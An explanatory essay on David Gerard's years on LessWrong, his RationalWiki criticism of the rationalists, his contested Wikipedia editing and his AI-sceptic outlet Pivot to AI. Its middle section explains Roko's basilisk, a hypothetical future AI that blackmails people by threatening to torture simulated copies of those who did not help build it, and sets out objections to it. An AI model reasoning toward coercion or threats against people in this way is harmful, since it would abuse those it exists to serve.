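# David Gerard's history with LessWrong and the rationalists, and its bearing on Pivot to AI

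## David Gerard, LessWrong and Pivot to AI

David Gerard is an Australian systems administrator and writer who lives in London. He became known as a critic of cryptocurrency and now runs Pivot to AI, a blog with a podcast and video series that is hostile both to the AI industry and to warnings that AI might destroy humanity. Many of those warnings come from the rationalists, a community interested in better reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, which grew up around the forum LessWrong and the blogs of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Gerard was a regular on LessWrong for about four years before he became one of its most persistent critics. The resulting quarrel has shaped how rationalists read his later writing, including his work on AI.

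Most of his earlier public work was on wikis. He became an administrator of the English-language Wikipedia in 2004, an unpaid post whose holders can lock and delete pages and block other editors, and was for a time its volunteer press contact in the United Kingdom. In 2024, a declared opponent who blogs as TracingWoodgrains published the longest account of his career. TracingWoodgrains credits him with more than 200,000 edits on Wikipedia and about 30,000 on RationalWiki, which he joined in 2008 and later served as system administrator. Gerard resigned as a Wikipedia administrator in July 2025, after a recall petition against him.

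Outside the wikis, his reputation rests on two books. *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017) criticised cryptocurrency for its energy use, the number of exchanges robbed by hackers, and the claim that bitcoin had ended the malpractice of ordinary banking. Gerard considered "smart contracts", programs that run automatically on a blockchain, neither smart nor legally contracts. The BBC and *The New York Review of Books* reviewed the book favourably. *Libra Shrugged* (2020) covered Facebook's plan for its own currency and central banks' reaction to it.

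### Two sites with similar names

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had helped to found a research institute on the subject, launched the forum LessWrong in February 2009. It was a spin-off from Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose main contributors since 2006 had been Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. LessWrong's core text remains "The Sequences", a long series of essays by Yudkowsky on how human judgement goes wrong and how to correct it. The essays make much use of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Users also discussed cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), life extension and the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 readers, a quarter said they had found the forum through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

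RationalWiki is two years older than LessWrong and has no connection with it. In April 2007 Peter Lipson, a physician, tried to correct a Conservapedia article that claimed abortion was linked to breast cancer. Conservapedia is a conservative American alternative to Wikipedia. Its administrators blocked him, and he and several other contributors started their own wiki, RationalWiki. RationalWiki's editors set out to refute pseudoscience and to document crank ideas, conspiracy theories, authoritarianism and fundamentalism, usually with much mockery and from a progressive standpoint.

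LessWrong's users were mostly trying to improve their own thinking, while RationalWiki's editors were mostly attacking other people's, but Gerard thought the two jobs belonged together. Rationalists speak of "raising the sanity waterline", meaning the general standard of reasoning in society, and he told them that this also involved "dredging the swamps and cleaning up toxic waste spills". He gave two reasons for the bad feeling: hardly anyone else wrote about LessWrong at the time, so its users gave RationalWiki's article about them more attention than it deserved, and they resented a rival's use of the word "rational". Gerard explained that RationalWiki was "really a skeptics' wiki" and got its name because someone else already owned the address skepticwiki.org when it started.

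That last remark comes from *RationalWiki's take on LW*, a May 2012 thread in which LordSnow (2012) invited comment on the wiki's treatment of the forum. A user called Vladimir_M gave a more serious explanation in the replies, arguing that RationalWiki's editors assumed by default that mainstream academia was right, or on political topics the respectable centre-left, and treated anyone who disagreed as a crackpot or an extremist. Vladimir_M accepted that this works well enough in physics, but said that on subjects where academics are themselves biased, the editors end up defending the bias with a sneer.

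Gerard answered that the effect was "relative to a US-based libertarian viewpoint" and asked for examples. To avoid being accused of picking a weak one, Vladimir_M chose RationalWiki's article on pseudoscience, which was linked at the top of its main page. The article treated peer review (the vetting of papers by other specialists before publication) as an essential part of science, although journals had imposed it widely only since the Second World War. Its writers also did not consider that a university department might itself practise pseudoscience. Another user, JoshuaZ, defended most of the article but agreed that one sentence was wrong to exclude from science any idea absent from peer-reviewed journals, since important results in mathematics and physics often circulate well before formal publication. Vladimir_M's two long replies to Gerard scored 52 and 53 points, while Gerard's request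 for examples scored 1.

The votes unsurprisingly reflect the sympathies of LessWrong's users. The argument had some merit, but it examined only one article in detail, and a similar argument could be made against LessWrong. About three years later, a user called TheAncientGeek returned to LordSnow's thread and suggested that LessWrong might look just as oddly ideological from the other side, since Yudkowsky had called the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics a "slam dunk". Vaniver, another regular, replied that this was Yudkowsky's opinion, and that the community was committed only to taking such ideas seriously. Even if Vaniver was right, the two sites were bound to conflict, because RationalWiki's editors set out to make fun of the kind of ideas, including cryonics, that LessWrong's users thought deserved an open-minded hearing.

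### Gerard's years on LessWrong

Gerard wrote about LessWrong before he joined it. In an early RationalWiki article, he called Yudkowsky's work thought-provoking and complained of a "personality cult" around its author. Paul Crowley, a friend who was already active on the forum, then urged him to join, and Gerard introduced himself there in October 2010. "LessWrong irritating me seems good for me," he wrote. "Or productive, anyway." He went on to post more than 3,000 comments, by TracingWoodgrains's count.

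Gerard was friendly towards LessWrong at first. He said he had expected it to be far weirder than it was, and he praised the number of "really smart people" there, thinking the Wikimedia world compared poorly. By early 2011 he was listing the benefits he got from taking part. He read the whole archive in order, including the comments, and according to another user he was also an administrator of the forum's wiki.

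He acted as a kind of go-between. He described LessWrong to RationalWiki's readers as their "teetotalling and disapproving older brother". He told LessWrong's readers that RationalWiki was "a silly wiki of no import in the wider world", read mostly by the people who wrote it, and advised them not to take it too seriously merely because it paid them attention. In a later comment in the same thread, he wondered whether LessWrong suffered from too little outside feedback and whether a publicity push would help. He recalled that Wikipedia had gone for years with almost no feedback and then become famous, and said that after six years of close involvement he still could not say whether that had been good for it.

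Gerard was already writing about Bitcoin, which became part of his later career, in 2011. That May he linked a critical article about it on LessWrong, with some ambivalence about the article's contents. A month later he had written a scathing article of his own and started a RationalWiki page mocking the currency.

Gerard's complaints also began early and were fairly consistent. He agreed with Scott Alexander that newcomers met a flood of posts that made no sense unless they already accepted the forum's beliefs about superhuman AI. He disliked the jargon and objected to the way users applied a favourite maxim, "politics is the mind-killer", which warns that political subjects spoil people's reasoning. He thought that in practice this left the forum's libertarian assumptions unexamined. A much later survey gives that complaint some support. Among 558 users in 2023, 32% called themselves liberal,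 25% libertarian and 22% social democratic. Talk of race and IQ, which a few users raised from time to time, repelled him most. When someone brought it up at a local meetup, he decided not to go to another.

Despite this, Gerard got on with people. Yudkowsky once gave him detailed criticism of RationalWiki's article on cold fusion, adding that "the right to mock has to be earned, not stolen", and another time said that Gerard was often critical but not a troll. Gerard lost his temper when Yudkowsky deleted another user's comment as trolling, but said in the same exchange that he did like the site.

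His tone changed in 2013. That August he commiserated with another unhappy user about "the racists, sexists and Libertarians" on the forum and the assumption that theirs were "fine positions to hold". By early 2014 he found much of LessWrong "utterly offputting and repellent". He stopped being a regular that year, and came back briefly in 2017 to argue about Wikipedia's article on the site. He had become preoccupied with Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong in 2010 about a future AI that punishes people who did not help create it, and with neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement with some adherents among the forum's users.

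Gerard declined to comment for TracingWoodgrains's article, but what he wrote at the time of the break suggests that he disliked the politics LessWrong's users were willing to tolerate. TracingWoodgrains mainly attributes the break to Gerard's disillusionment with the internet. In this account, Gerard had devoted two decades to the idea of the internet as a free and reasonable place, and felt that it had failed him. The turning point came in August 2013, when he locked Wikipedia's article on Chelsea Manning under her new name. Wikipedia's arbitration committee admonished him and banned a close friend who had publicly taken his side. LessWrong, where he happened to be spending his time as online politics polarised, became the "go-to scapegoat".

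TracingWoodgrains offers the scapegoat idea as an impression, and several LessWrong readers who otherwise welcomed the article objected to it. One, who had dealt with Gerard online and found him baffling, said the article asserted the psychological story but never really showed it. The dates also weaken the idea. The remark about racists, sexists and libertarians came a couple of weeks before the Manning dispute, and Gerard had been complaining of a libertarian slant since at least May 2012, so his objections predate the event that supposedly soured him. The dispute may well have used up his patience, but that is a guess.

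After leaving, he became a frequent commenter on SneerClub, a forum for mocking rationalists that began on Reddit and later moved to the independent site awful.systems. He still posts there under the name dgerard.

### Pivot to AI

Pivot to AI grew out of Gerard's writing about the cryptocurrency industry with the journalist Amy Castor. The two founded it to cover AI in the same spirit. It was running by October 2024, when the podcaster Stilgherrian (2024) introduced Gerard as "co-editor of the newsletter Pivot to AI" in *The 9pm AI Just Doesn’t Work with David Gerard (#NotAllAI)*. In a photo caption on the same page, Gerard was described as ready for the AI revolution, "except it won't happen".

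Gerard publishes short, frequent posts on *Pivot to AI*, each about one news item and accompanied by a podcast episode. He attacked Microsoft in October 2025 for tracking how much employees use its Copilot assistant, and the Associated Press in April 2026 for replacing journalists with AI. In the podcast's listing in October 2025, he described it as "a short daily look at the latest foolishness from the AI bubble", followed by the slogan "It can't be that stupid, you must be prompting it wrong." The slogan parodies the excuse that a chatbot's bad answer must be the user's fault for wording the request badly. Gerard asks his audience for money through Patreon and Ko-fi, sells shirts and mugs, and invites story tips by email.

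By early April 2026, Gerard listed *Pivot to AI* as "every weekday", and he keeps close to that schedule. The podcast went from 217 episodes in mid-October 2025 to 333 in early April 2026, which is 116 episodes in about 126 weekdays.

It is less clear who makes Pivot to AI now. Both listings name only Gerard as the author, and he was again the guest when Stilgherrian (2026) returned to the subject in February 2026 in *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard*. He is plainly the outlet's public face, but a podcast credit is weak evidence of who edits a blog, and Castor may still be involved. Gerard's history with LessWrong, which Castor does not share, bears on Pivot to AI only to the extent that the outlet is his work.

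### Timeline

- February 2009: Yudkowsky launches LessWrong.
- October 2010: Gerard introduces himself on the forum.
- June 2011: Gerard publishes his first article against Bitcoin.
- May 2012: Gerard and Vladimir_M argue over RationalWiki's politics.
- August 2013: The Manning dispute breaks out on Wikipedia.
- 2014: Gerard stops posting regularly on LessWrong.
- 2017: *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* appears.
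- 2020: *Libra Shrugged* appears.
- 2021: Wikipedia's editors ban Gerard from the subject of Scott Alexander.
- 2024: TracingWoodgrains publishes the critical account of Gerard's career; by October, Pivot to AI is running.
- July 2025: Gerard resigns as a Wikipedia administrator.
- April 2026: The Pivot to AI podcast reaches 333 episodes.

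## Gerard's case against LessWrong on RationalWiki, and the replies

Gerard made his case against LessWrong mainly in RationalWiki's articles. In *Reliable Sources*, TracingWoodgrains describes him as the primary editor of the article on LessWrong and says he returned to the one on Roko's basilisk hundreds of times. From early 2014 he gave the article on neoreaction similar attention. Other people wrote parts of all three, so any one sentence may not be his, but together the articles are a fair guide to what he thought was wrong with the forum.

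### Deference and speculation

The RationalWiki article *LessWrong*, as it stood in 2021, begins by calling the forum's best writing articulate and thoughtful. It credits users with giving generously to charity and sometimes changing their minds in an argument, but complains that "the good bits are not original and the original bits are not good". According to the article, Yudkowsky took his account of human bias from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, while his more original essays on quantum physics mix a useful introduction with opinions that a beginner cannot tell apart from the physics.

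The editors think this matters because users defer to Yudkowsky. Users treat the Sequences, which are longer than *The Lord of the Rings*, as required reading and take most of their jargon from them. Some of this jargon renames existing philosophical ideas. "Requiredism", for example, is compatibilism, the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world. The editors also describe a critic who wanted to end a long quarrel with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky proposed that the critic put a notice on every one of his own blog posts, calling Yudkowsky "a decent and honest person with no ill intent".

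There is good evidence that LessWrong's users were less deferential to Yudkowsky than the RationalWiki article suggests. By the editors' own account, the most popular post in the forum's history was a harsh assessment of his research institute by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Readers also disagreed with him about physics. In *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016), which covers the forum and the blogs that grew out of it, respondents gave an average probability of 45% to the many-worlds interpretation, which Yudkowsky had called a "slam dunk". Only 2.9% had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork.

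The complaint about speculation is stronger. LessWrong's users have a slogan, "shut up and multiply", which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value and trusting the answer even when it feels wrong. If the outcome is the survival of humanity, a tiny probability still gives an enormous product. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^50 future lives comes to 10^41 lives, which no ordinary charity can match. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, once claimed to save eight lives for every dollar donated. Asked about that figure in 2014, Anna Salamon said that her estimate had since fallen but was still high, and that she would not call any particular calculation robust.

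GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky made much the same objection in 2012 and concluded that donating to the institute would set back the institute's own cause. He later retracted some of this. LessWrong's users also had a name for the problem, "Pascal's mugging", and many considered it a mistake to let tiny probabilities of huge outcomes dominate a decision. So RationalWiki's editors were pointing to a real weakness, but people on the forum were already discussing it.

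### How Roko's basilisk works

The editors' main evidence was Roko's basilisk. The argument combines several ideas already familiar on LessWrong, and it fails if any one of them is wrong.

It starts from a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superhuman AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. More than 150,000 people die every day. An AI that could have saved them would have reason to wish somebody had built it sooner.

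The next assumption, which Yudkowsky holds, is that a mind is a pattern of information and that an accurate copy of you running on a computer would be you, not just someone very similar. If so, a future AI could punish someone long dead by re-creating them and tormenting the copy. A reader who does not identify with the copy has no selfish reason to fear this.

The argument also needs an unusual theory of decision-making, usually introduced with Newcomb's problem. A nearly infallible predictor offers you two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. The predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Causal decision theory, the standard account, recommends taking both boxes, because your choice cannot now change what is inside. Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory, recommends taking only the opaque box,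 and people who reason this way leave with the million. Under this theory, you should choose as if you were settling the result of the predictor's calculation as well as your own, because it had to work through your reasoning to predict you. Yudkowsky never presented the theory in finished form.

The same reasoning seems to allow threats from the future. Suppose Alice lives now, Bob will live a century later, and Alice can work out exactly how Bob will behave. If she knows that Bob will harm something she cares about unless she leaves him money, she has a reason to pay, even though Bob does not exist yet. If Bob follows causal decision theory, he will not carry out the threat, because punishing her cannot change what she did, and Alice will know that. If he follows timeless decision theory, he may see his decision and hers as linked and carry out the threat. Users called such bargains "acausal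 trade" because neither party can affect the other in the ordinary way.

Roko put the AI in Bob's place and LessWrong's readers in Alice's. The AI might punish everyone who had understood that creating it was important but had not given all they could. It would have no reason to punish people who had never heard of the idea, because a threat cannot influence someone who doesn't know about it. Reading the argument therefore seemed to put the reader in danger. The name "basilisk" comes from a David Langford story about an image that harms whoever looks at it.

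There are several good objections. An AI that already exists gains nothing by torturing anyone, and would do better if people believed the threat and it never used resources to carry it out. Someone who firmly ignores such threats also gives the AI no reason to make them. Alice needs to know Bob in detail, and no human knows a superintelligence that well. Finally, one can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people for helping to build it. This is the usual objection to Pascal's wager, that there are many possible gods who want different things.

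RationalWiki's editors make most of these points themselves in a section of *Roko's basilisk* for readers frightened by the idea. They list the assumptions behind it and remind readers that each added condition makes the whole story less probable. This section is the most useful part of the article, and it relies heavily on Yudkowsky's own essays about probability.

### The post, the ban and the publicity

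Roko was a prolific LessWrong user and an intern at the Singularity Institute when he published the argument on 23 July 2010. As a way out, he suggested buying a lottery ticket and promising any winnings to AI research. On the many-worlds view, some version of the buyer would win, and this would count as having paid. His main conclusion was that Yudkowsky's design for a benevolent AI was dangerous and should change. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring the institute a mob with pitchforks instead of more donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

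Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told him, in capital letters, not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. Within four hours he had deleted the post and all its comments, saying that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko had mentioned one person at the institute who was having nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky then banned the subject from the forum.

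The ban lasted until October 2015, and it failed. Roko left and deleted his other posts, then came back briefly and wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. Another user threatened to email right-wing bloggers every time a moderator deleted a post, hoping to provoke harmful regulation and so make a catastrophe very slightly more likely. The moderators kept deleting discussions, most of which were arguments against the basilisk, so anxious readers lost access to the material most likely to calm them.

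Some of those readers emailed RationalWiki's editors, whose article on LessWrong had mentioned the basilisk when almost nobody else was discussing it in public. The editors say they wrote a separate article on the basilisk because of these emails, and the person who started it later reported that no more had arrived since. The article gave people help that LessWrong's moderators were refusing them, though Gerard and his colleagues may have had other aims too.

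RationalWiki's account also became the standard history of the basilisk affair, and for several years it was the main source on a subject that LessWrong's users could not discuss on their own forum. In 2014, the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk and *Slate* published a long article about it. The critic Elizabeth Sandifer later cited RationalWiki's version in a book. In a 2016 community survey, 314 respondents said they had read the argument on RationalWiki, nearly as many as the 323 who had read it in Roko's post.

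One mistake probably spread this way. RationalWiki's editors introduce the basilisk as a futurist Pascal's wager suggesting that people should accept certain ideas about AI or pay for its development. *Business Insider* and *Outer Places* gave similar accounts, and LessWrong's defenders suspected them of repeating RationalWiki's. Roko was arguing the opposite, and the defenders pointed out that nobody had produced an example of anyone using the basilisk to raise money. The editors acknowledge further down that Roko wanted to expose a flaw in Yudkowsky's plan, but a journalist in a hurry could easily have missed it.

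### Did anyone believe it?

An anonymous editor first added the story to RationalWiki a few months after the deletion, with the comment "Yes they really do believe that." Many critics likewise inferred that Yudkowsky must have thought the threat was real because he had deleted the post. By 2021 the editors were much more careful, conceding that neither Yudkowsky nor LessWrong advocated the basilisk but maintaining that both accepted almost all of its premises and that some users took it seriously.

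The editors quote several of Yudkowsky's replies, including his 2010 outburst, in which he said the right response to such blackmail is to ignore it. They also quote his later statement that the chance of a benevolent AI torturing people who had not helped it was "~0", and that he had never said otherwise. He called removing the post "a huge mistake". A footnote adds his remark that nobody on Earth, himself included, knows enough about such an AI to be blackmailed by it.

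RationalWiki's editors left out the most important explanation, which Yudkowsky gave on Reddit. He wrote that it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right. He was shocked that Roko, who did think the idea might work, had published it anyway. He worried that someone might find a variant that avoided the obvious objections, and since the idea could do nobody any good, he saw no reason to leave it up. The editors instead say that he repeatedly called his opponents' arguments flawed and refused to explain why, "ostensibly" because he feared the consequences.

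Yudkowsky gave his explanation years later, and it is convenient for him, but it fits what he wrote at the time. In 2010 he said that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do evil things, but he also doubted that anyone foolish enough to dwell on the idea knew enough to be in danger. He was clearly worried about something close to Roko's argument. The evidence doesn't show that he believed the argument itself, as some critics concluded, although he encouraged that conclusion by shouting at Roko and then forbidding discussion.

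Of the 1,469 users who judged Roko's argument in the 2016 survey, 72% called it incorrect, 5% called it correct, and 23% thought it correct as far as it went but did not accept its conclusions. About a fifth of respondents had felt some anxiety about it, but for most this was brief. Some 47% had never worried about it, another 47% had worried for an hour or less, and 6% had worried for a day or more. Respondents had had six years to hear the objections, so the figures cannot show how many were frightened in 2010. Most commenters rejected the argument then too, though a few complained that Roko had endangered them by publishing it.

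RationalWiki's editors were therefore right that the idea distressed some people and that the ban made matters worse. The claim that LessWrong's users generally believed in the basilisk is false.

### Neoreaction

The charge that LessWrong was hospitable to the far right is harder to assess, because it can mean several things. Neoreactionaries want a return to older, more hierarchical forms of government, and many of them believe in racial differences in intelligence. RationalWiki's editors say neoreactionaries "largely incubated" on LessWrong and its predecessor, Overcoming Bias. They blame the maxim "politics is the mind-killer", which they think shielded both neoreactionaries and libertarians from argument.

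*Neoreactionary movement* sets out the evidence. Curtis Yarvin, who founded the movement under the name Mencius Moldbug, commented extensively on Overcoming Bias. For a long time, according to the article, LessWrong was the only place people would encounter these ideas without stumbling on a neoreactionary blog. Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute and was at one point its advocacy director, later became a prominent neoreactionary. In 2013 he listed the movement's core beliefs, including that people are unequal and that democracy should end.

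Anissimov gave TracingWoodgrains a different account of his own case. He began volunteering for the institute around 2002, when he was nineteen, and started reading Yarvin in 2008 or 2009. He hid this from his colleagues because he feared losing his friends, whom he remembered as typical Berkeley liberals. He spoke openly only after the institute let him go in 2012. He then started the blog More Right, which rationalists linked to at first but soon avoided. This is one man's recollection, given to a writer friendly to the rationalists, but it suggests that he did not expect his views to be welcome. He could still have found Yarvin through Overcoming Bias, where Yarvin was commenting at about that time.

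Other evidence comes from the forum itself. The person who started the thread *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?* had discovered the movement through LessWrong, and politely invited neoreactionaries there to describe their "conversion". Andrew Hickey, a novelist and former user, recalled "this virulent racist who keeps talking about IQ" and eventually concluded that the place should be burned down. *Criticisms of the rationalist movement*, a page on LessWrong's own wiki, calls neoreaction "notoriously adjacent" to the community. RationalWiki's editors see a deeper connection, arguing that Yudkowsky's goal, a single benevolent AI governing everything for everyone's good, closely resembles the neoreactionaries' ideal ruler. The resemblance is superficial, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to take its values from humanity as a whole, whereas neoreactionaries reject equality on principle.

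The rationalists' leading writers were hostile to neoreaction. Yudkowsky publicly repudiated it and wanted people to block neoreactionaries instead of arguing with them. Scott Alexander published a long rebuttal, the *Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, in October 2013. RationalWiki's editors report both, and add that the neoreactionaries took offence and left, many of them for the comments on Alexander's blog. One sympathiser wrote on LessWrong that neoreactionaries were part of the "rationalist diaspora", but had left because the forum was a bad place to say anything politically incorrect. This supports the claim that the two groups have a shared history, but undermines the claim that neoreactionaries were warmly welcomed on LessWrong.

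Few survey respondents called themselves neoreactionary. In 2016, 28 did, which is 0.92% of 3,060. Many people skipped the question, so a fairer figure is 1.8% of the 1,515 people in the survey's table of political groups. Users quoting earlier surveys gave 2% for 2014 and 3% for a previous year. By comparison, the 2016 table included 245 left-libertarians, 237 social democrats and 217 progressives.

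A survey of how users label themselves shows that neoreactionaries were a small minority of respondents, but not how much they wrote or how many other users shared their views on race while rejecting the label. Many neoreactionaries had also left by 2016. More importantly, RationalWiki's editors were making a claim about where neoreactionaries came from, while the survey measures what share of respondents were neoreactionaries. If a movement has only a few hundred members, most of them could have passed through a large forum and still made up 2% of its users. Testing the claim would require a survey of neoreactionaries.

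"Largely incubated" still seems too strong. Yarvin began his own blog in 2007, two years before LessWrong existed, and his readers did not need the forum to find him. The evidence supports the narrower criticism that LessWrong's users gave neoreactionaries a patient hearing when many other communities would have thrown them out. TracingWoodgrains more or less concedes this but attributes it to the forum's openness. Gerard regarded it as a moral failure, so the two disagree more about values than facts.

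### Effective altruism

Gerard extended the criticism to effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or effort, when he created a RationalWiki article about it in April 2014. According to TracingWoodgrains, he described its members as "well-off libertarians congratulating each other on what wonderful human beings they are". He wrote that they took harmful jobs and excused this by choosing their charities well, without ever questioning the system that caused the problems.

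A few months later, some effective altruists tried to improve the article, trusting RationalWiki's statement that it accepted constructive changes. One of them added more of the movement's own perspective, and Gerard reverted the edit. Kelsey Piper, later a journalist at *Vox*, also tried, and a different user reverted her edit. The effective altruists did not try again. TracingWoodgrains considers this the most troubling of Gerard's feuds because these critics had come in good faith. But RationalWiki has never claimed to be neutral, and its editors had no particular duty to let a movement's supporters rewrite an article that criticised it.

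The article did become milder. The 2021 version, *Effective altruism*, no longer contains the lines that TracingWoodgrains quotes, and it explains fairly clearly how GiveWell evaluates charities. It traces the philosophy to Peter Singer's 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* and the movement to the circle around LessWrong. The phrase "effectively altruistic" appeared in 2003 on the wiki of an earlier Yudkowsky mailing list, in an argument that donating to the Singularity Institute did more good than donating to fight HIV.

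They also joke that the movement's concern for the long-term future amounts to "sending money to Eliezer Yudkowsky". Their own figures show that this was a minority interest. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 211 respondents had given to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to Yudkowsky's institute. Even the rationalists who answered the 2016 survey gave about $484,000 to the malaria charity and about $142,000 to the institute.

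## The dispute over Gerard's Wikipedia editing

RationalWiki's editors openly take sides, so Gerard broke no rule by attacking LessWrong there. Wikipedia has many more readers, and its editors are supposed to be neutral. The more serious accusation is that he took his RationalWiki quarrels to Wikipedia and used its rules to win them.

### The rules

Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, and the site keeps a public record of every change. Editors who disagree argue on the article's "talk page", and can ask for help on noticeboards if they can't reach agreement. Editors may not add their own research. They must rely on "reliable sources", which are publications that editors accept as support for a statement, and fairly represent the significant views in those sources.

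What Wikipedia articles say depends a great deal on which publications the editors accept as sources. In 2017 they decided to stop citing the *Daily Mail*, and they have since argued over many other publications, rating them on a scale from reliable to "deprecated". Once a publication has a bad rating, an editor can delete citations of it without debating each one. About a dozen people gave the *Washington Free Beacon*, a conservative online newspaper, its low rating in three short discussions.

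Wikipedia also has rules about conflicts of interest, meaning outside relationships or disputes that could bias an editor. One rule says that an editor who is in a significant dispute with someone, on Wikipedia or elsewhere, should not edit "that person's biography or other material about that person", even if the edits are accurate. Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, once told a different editor that being in conflict with a man was "reason enough to step away from the article", whether or not Wales believed the man.

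### TracingWoodgrains's article

Most of the case against Gerard comes from TracingWoodgrains's *Reliable Sources*. TracingWoodgrains searched archives and logs, interviewed dozens of people on and off the record, and linked to many of the edits in question. The article opens with a warning that it is the view of "a close onlooker" with strong opinions. Its author has many friends among rationalists and effective altruists, and decided to write it after Gerard boasted of providing background for a harsh *Guardian* article about a conference TracingWoodgrains had attended.

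Gerard refused to comment. "I can't see this as any sort of productive use of my time," he replied, adding that the public records would no doubt supply enough material. His side therefore comes mainly from what he wrote during the disputes, much of it quoted by an opponent.

The LessWrong readers who doubted the article's account of Gerard's motives also complained that it read too much like a story. TracingWoodgrains answered that the opinions were labelled as opinions, and that few people would have read a plain list of Wikipedia edits. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the article was too kind to LessWrong and understated LessWrong's links with neoreaction. The commenter mentioned an afterparty that Curtis Yarvin had recently held around Manifest, a conference popular with rationalists.

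The article is most dependable when it describes a particular edit, and less so when it explains why Gerard made it. Some of the facts also look different when checked. TracingWoodgrains writes that Wikipedia's arbitration committee, an elected panel that has the last word in disputes, removed Gerard's access to users' IP addresses in 2009 after he had apparently used it to publish a political blogger's personal information. A reader who followed the links found that Gerard had boasted of once investigating the blogger's Wikipedia accounts, received a veiled threat by email, and published the email with its technical headers. The committee had warned him about his behaviour before and considered this unacceptable, but it is a different offence from leaking an address from Wikipedia's own records. The committee later withdrew its decision under pressure from the Wikimedia Foundation's lawyer.

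### Gerard as a judge of sources

By 2024 Gerard had made more than 50,000 edits to remove sources that Wikipedia's editors considered unreliable. TracingWoodgrains accuses him of judging publications by their politics. On RationalWiki he had written of the *Huffington Post* that "the truth is not in them", but on Wikipedia he called it a perfectly normal news organisation. When another editor listed false stories in *PinkNews*, an LGBT news site, Gerard replied that the complaints had not checked out and that the site's handling of them had been exemplary. He was much harder on *The Free Press*, founded by the former *New York Times* editor Bari Weiss, saying that if it reported that the sky was blue, he would look for another source.

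Gerard had worried about this kind of editing himself years earlier. In an essay on Wikipedia's procedures, most of which he wrote, he and his friend Elizabeth Sandifer warned that editors were applying the guideline on reliable sources robotically, gutting articles or using it as a "bludgeon" against opponents. On LessWrong in 2011, he called it absurd to regard newspapers as reliable and said anyone who had been quoted in one would laugh at the idea.

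These examples suggest that Gerard was more willing to forgive publications he agreed with. They are weaker evidence of misconduct, because an opponent chose them and a newspaper can deserve mockery and still be good enough for routine facts. Gerard was also only one of many editors. Others generally agreed with him about *The Free Press*, but they kept the libertarian magazine *Reason* as a reliable source even though he advised avoiding it wherever possible.

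### The circular sourcing charge

The best-known accusation is that Gerard manufactured a source. Wikipedia's editors could not cite RationalWiki or Gerard's own opinions for the claim that LessWrong was tied to neoreaction. According to TracingWoodgrains, he avoided this restriction by passing his ideas to a friend who was writing a book and then citing a review of the book. This is circular sourcing, in which an editor cites his own claim, repeated by someone else, as independent support.

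A *TechCrunch* article had already remarked that neoreactionaries occasionally turned up on sites such as Hacker News and LessWrong, and for years Wikipedia's text on LessWrong had included a sentence saying that articles about neoreactionaries mentioned the forum. The dispute is about how Gerard turned this passing mention into a separate section.

The chain starts with Gerard's work on RationalWiki, which is clearly documented in the site's edit histories. One of his first changes to its neoreaction article, in 2014, was to add references to LessWrong, including the fact that Michael Anissimov had worked for Yudkowsky's institute.

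The next link is *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a self-published essay collection by Sandifer, the friend whom the arbitration committee had banned from Wikipedia after the Manning dispute. When Gerard advertised her crowdfunding campaign in May 2016, he said he had spent six months "researching, editing, copyediting and helping with the publicity". Sandifer thanked him in the acknowledgements for directing her to sources, and cited RationalWiki's article on Roko's basilisk. His involvement is therefore well documented, but this evidence doesn't establish TracingWoodgrains's stronger claim that the main essay is "Gerard's masterwork". The essay moves from Yudkowsky and Yarvin to William Blake, Milton and Frantz Fanon, and even in TracingWoodgrains's hostile description, it reads like the work of a literary critic with plenty of her own ideas.

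Adam Riggio then wrote an essay about the book. TracingWoodgrains calls him "another friend" in one place and a friend of a friend in another, and says that Gerard and Sandifer "got" him to review it. The article does not show that either asked him to. Riggio may have heard of the book through people he knew, as reviewers of small-press books often do.

The public record shows that after Riggio's essay appeared, Gerard added it to Wikipedia's article on LessWrong, noting that he was supplying more reliable sources for the claim about neoreaction. He later used it to replace a citation for Yudkowsky's dislike of neoreactionaries, which let him quote, in a footnote, Riggio's statement that Yudkowsky "counts many reactionaries among his fanbase".

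Gerard helped with a book and then cited a favourable source about it in an article on a subject he had campaigned against for years. He should have left the citation to somebody else. But nobody has proved that he planned the whole sequence, or that Sandifer and Riggio were merely repeating him.

His treatment of other evidence also counts against him. When an editor pointed out that neoreaction was not popular on LessWrong, Gerard added a survey in which fewer than 2% of users identified with it. He deserves some credit for that. But he then questioned the survey's reliability several times, and eventually deleted it while giving neoreaction a separate section. Readers of the later version would have learned that LessWrong had a connection to neoreaction, but not how few users it involved.

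Gerard also cited the right-wing site *Breitbart* and the German newspaper *FAZ*, both of which had linked neoreaction to LessWrong. TracingWoodgrains suspects that their writers took the idea from Gerard's articles, but presents this as a guess. One *Breitbart* writer could not remember the context and the other did not reply. *FAZ*'s editors said the notes for their seven-year-old article no longer existed. If the guess is right, the loop extended well beyond one book and one review. But the *Breitbart* and *FAZ* writers could equally have noticed neoreactionaries on LessWrong themselves, as *TechCrunch* had.

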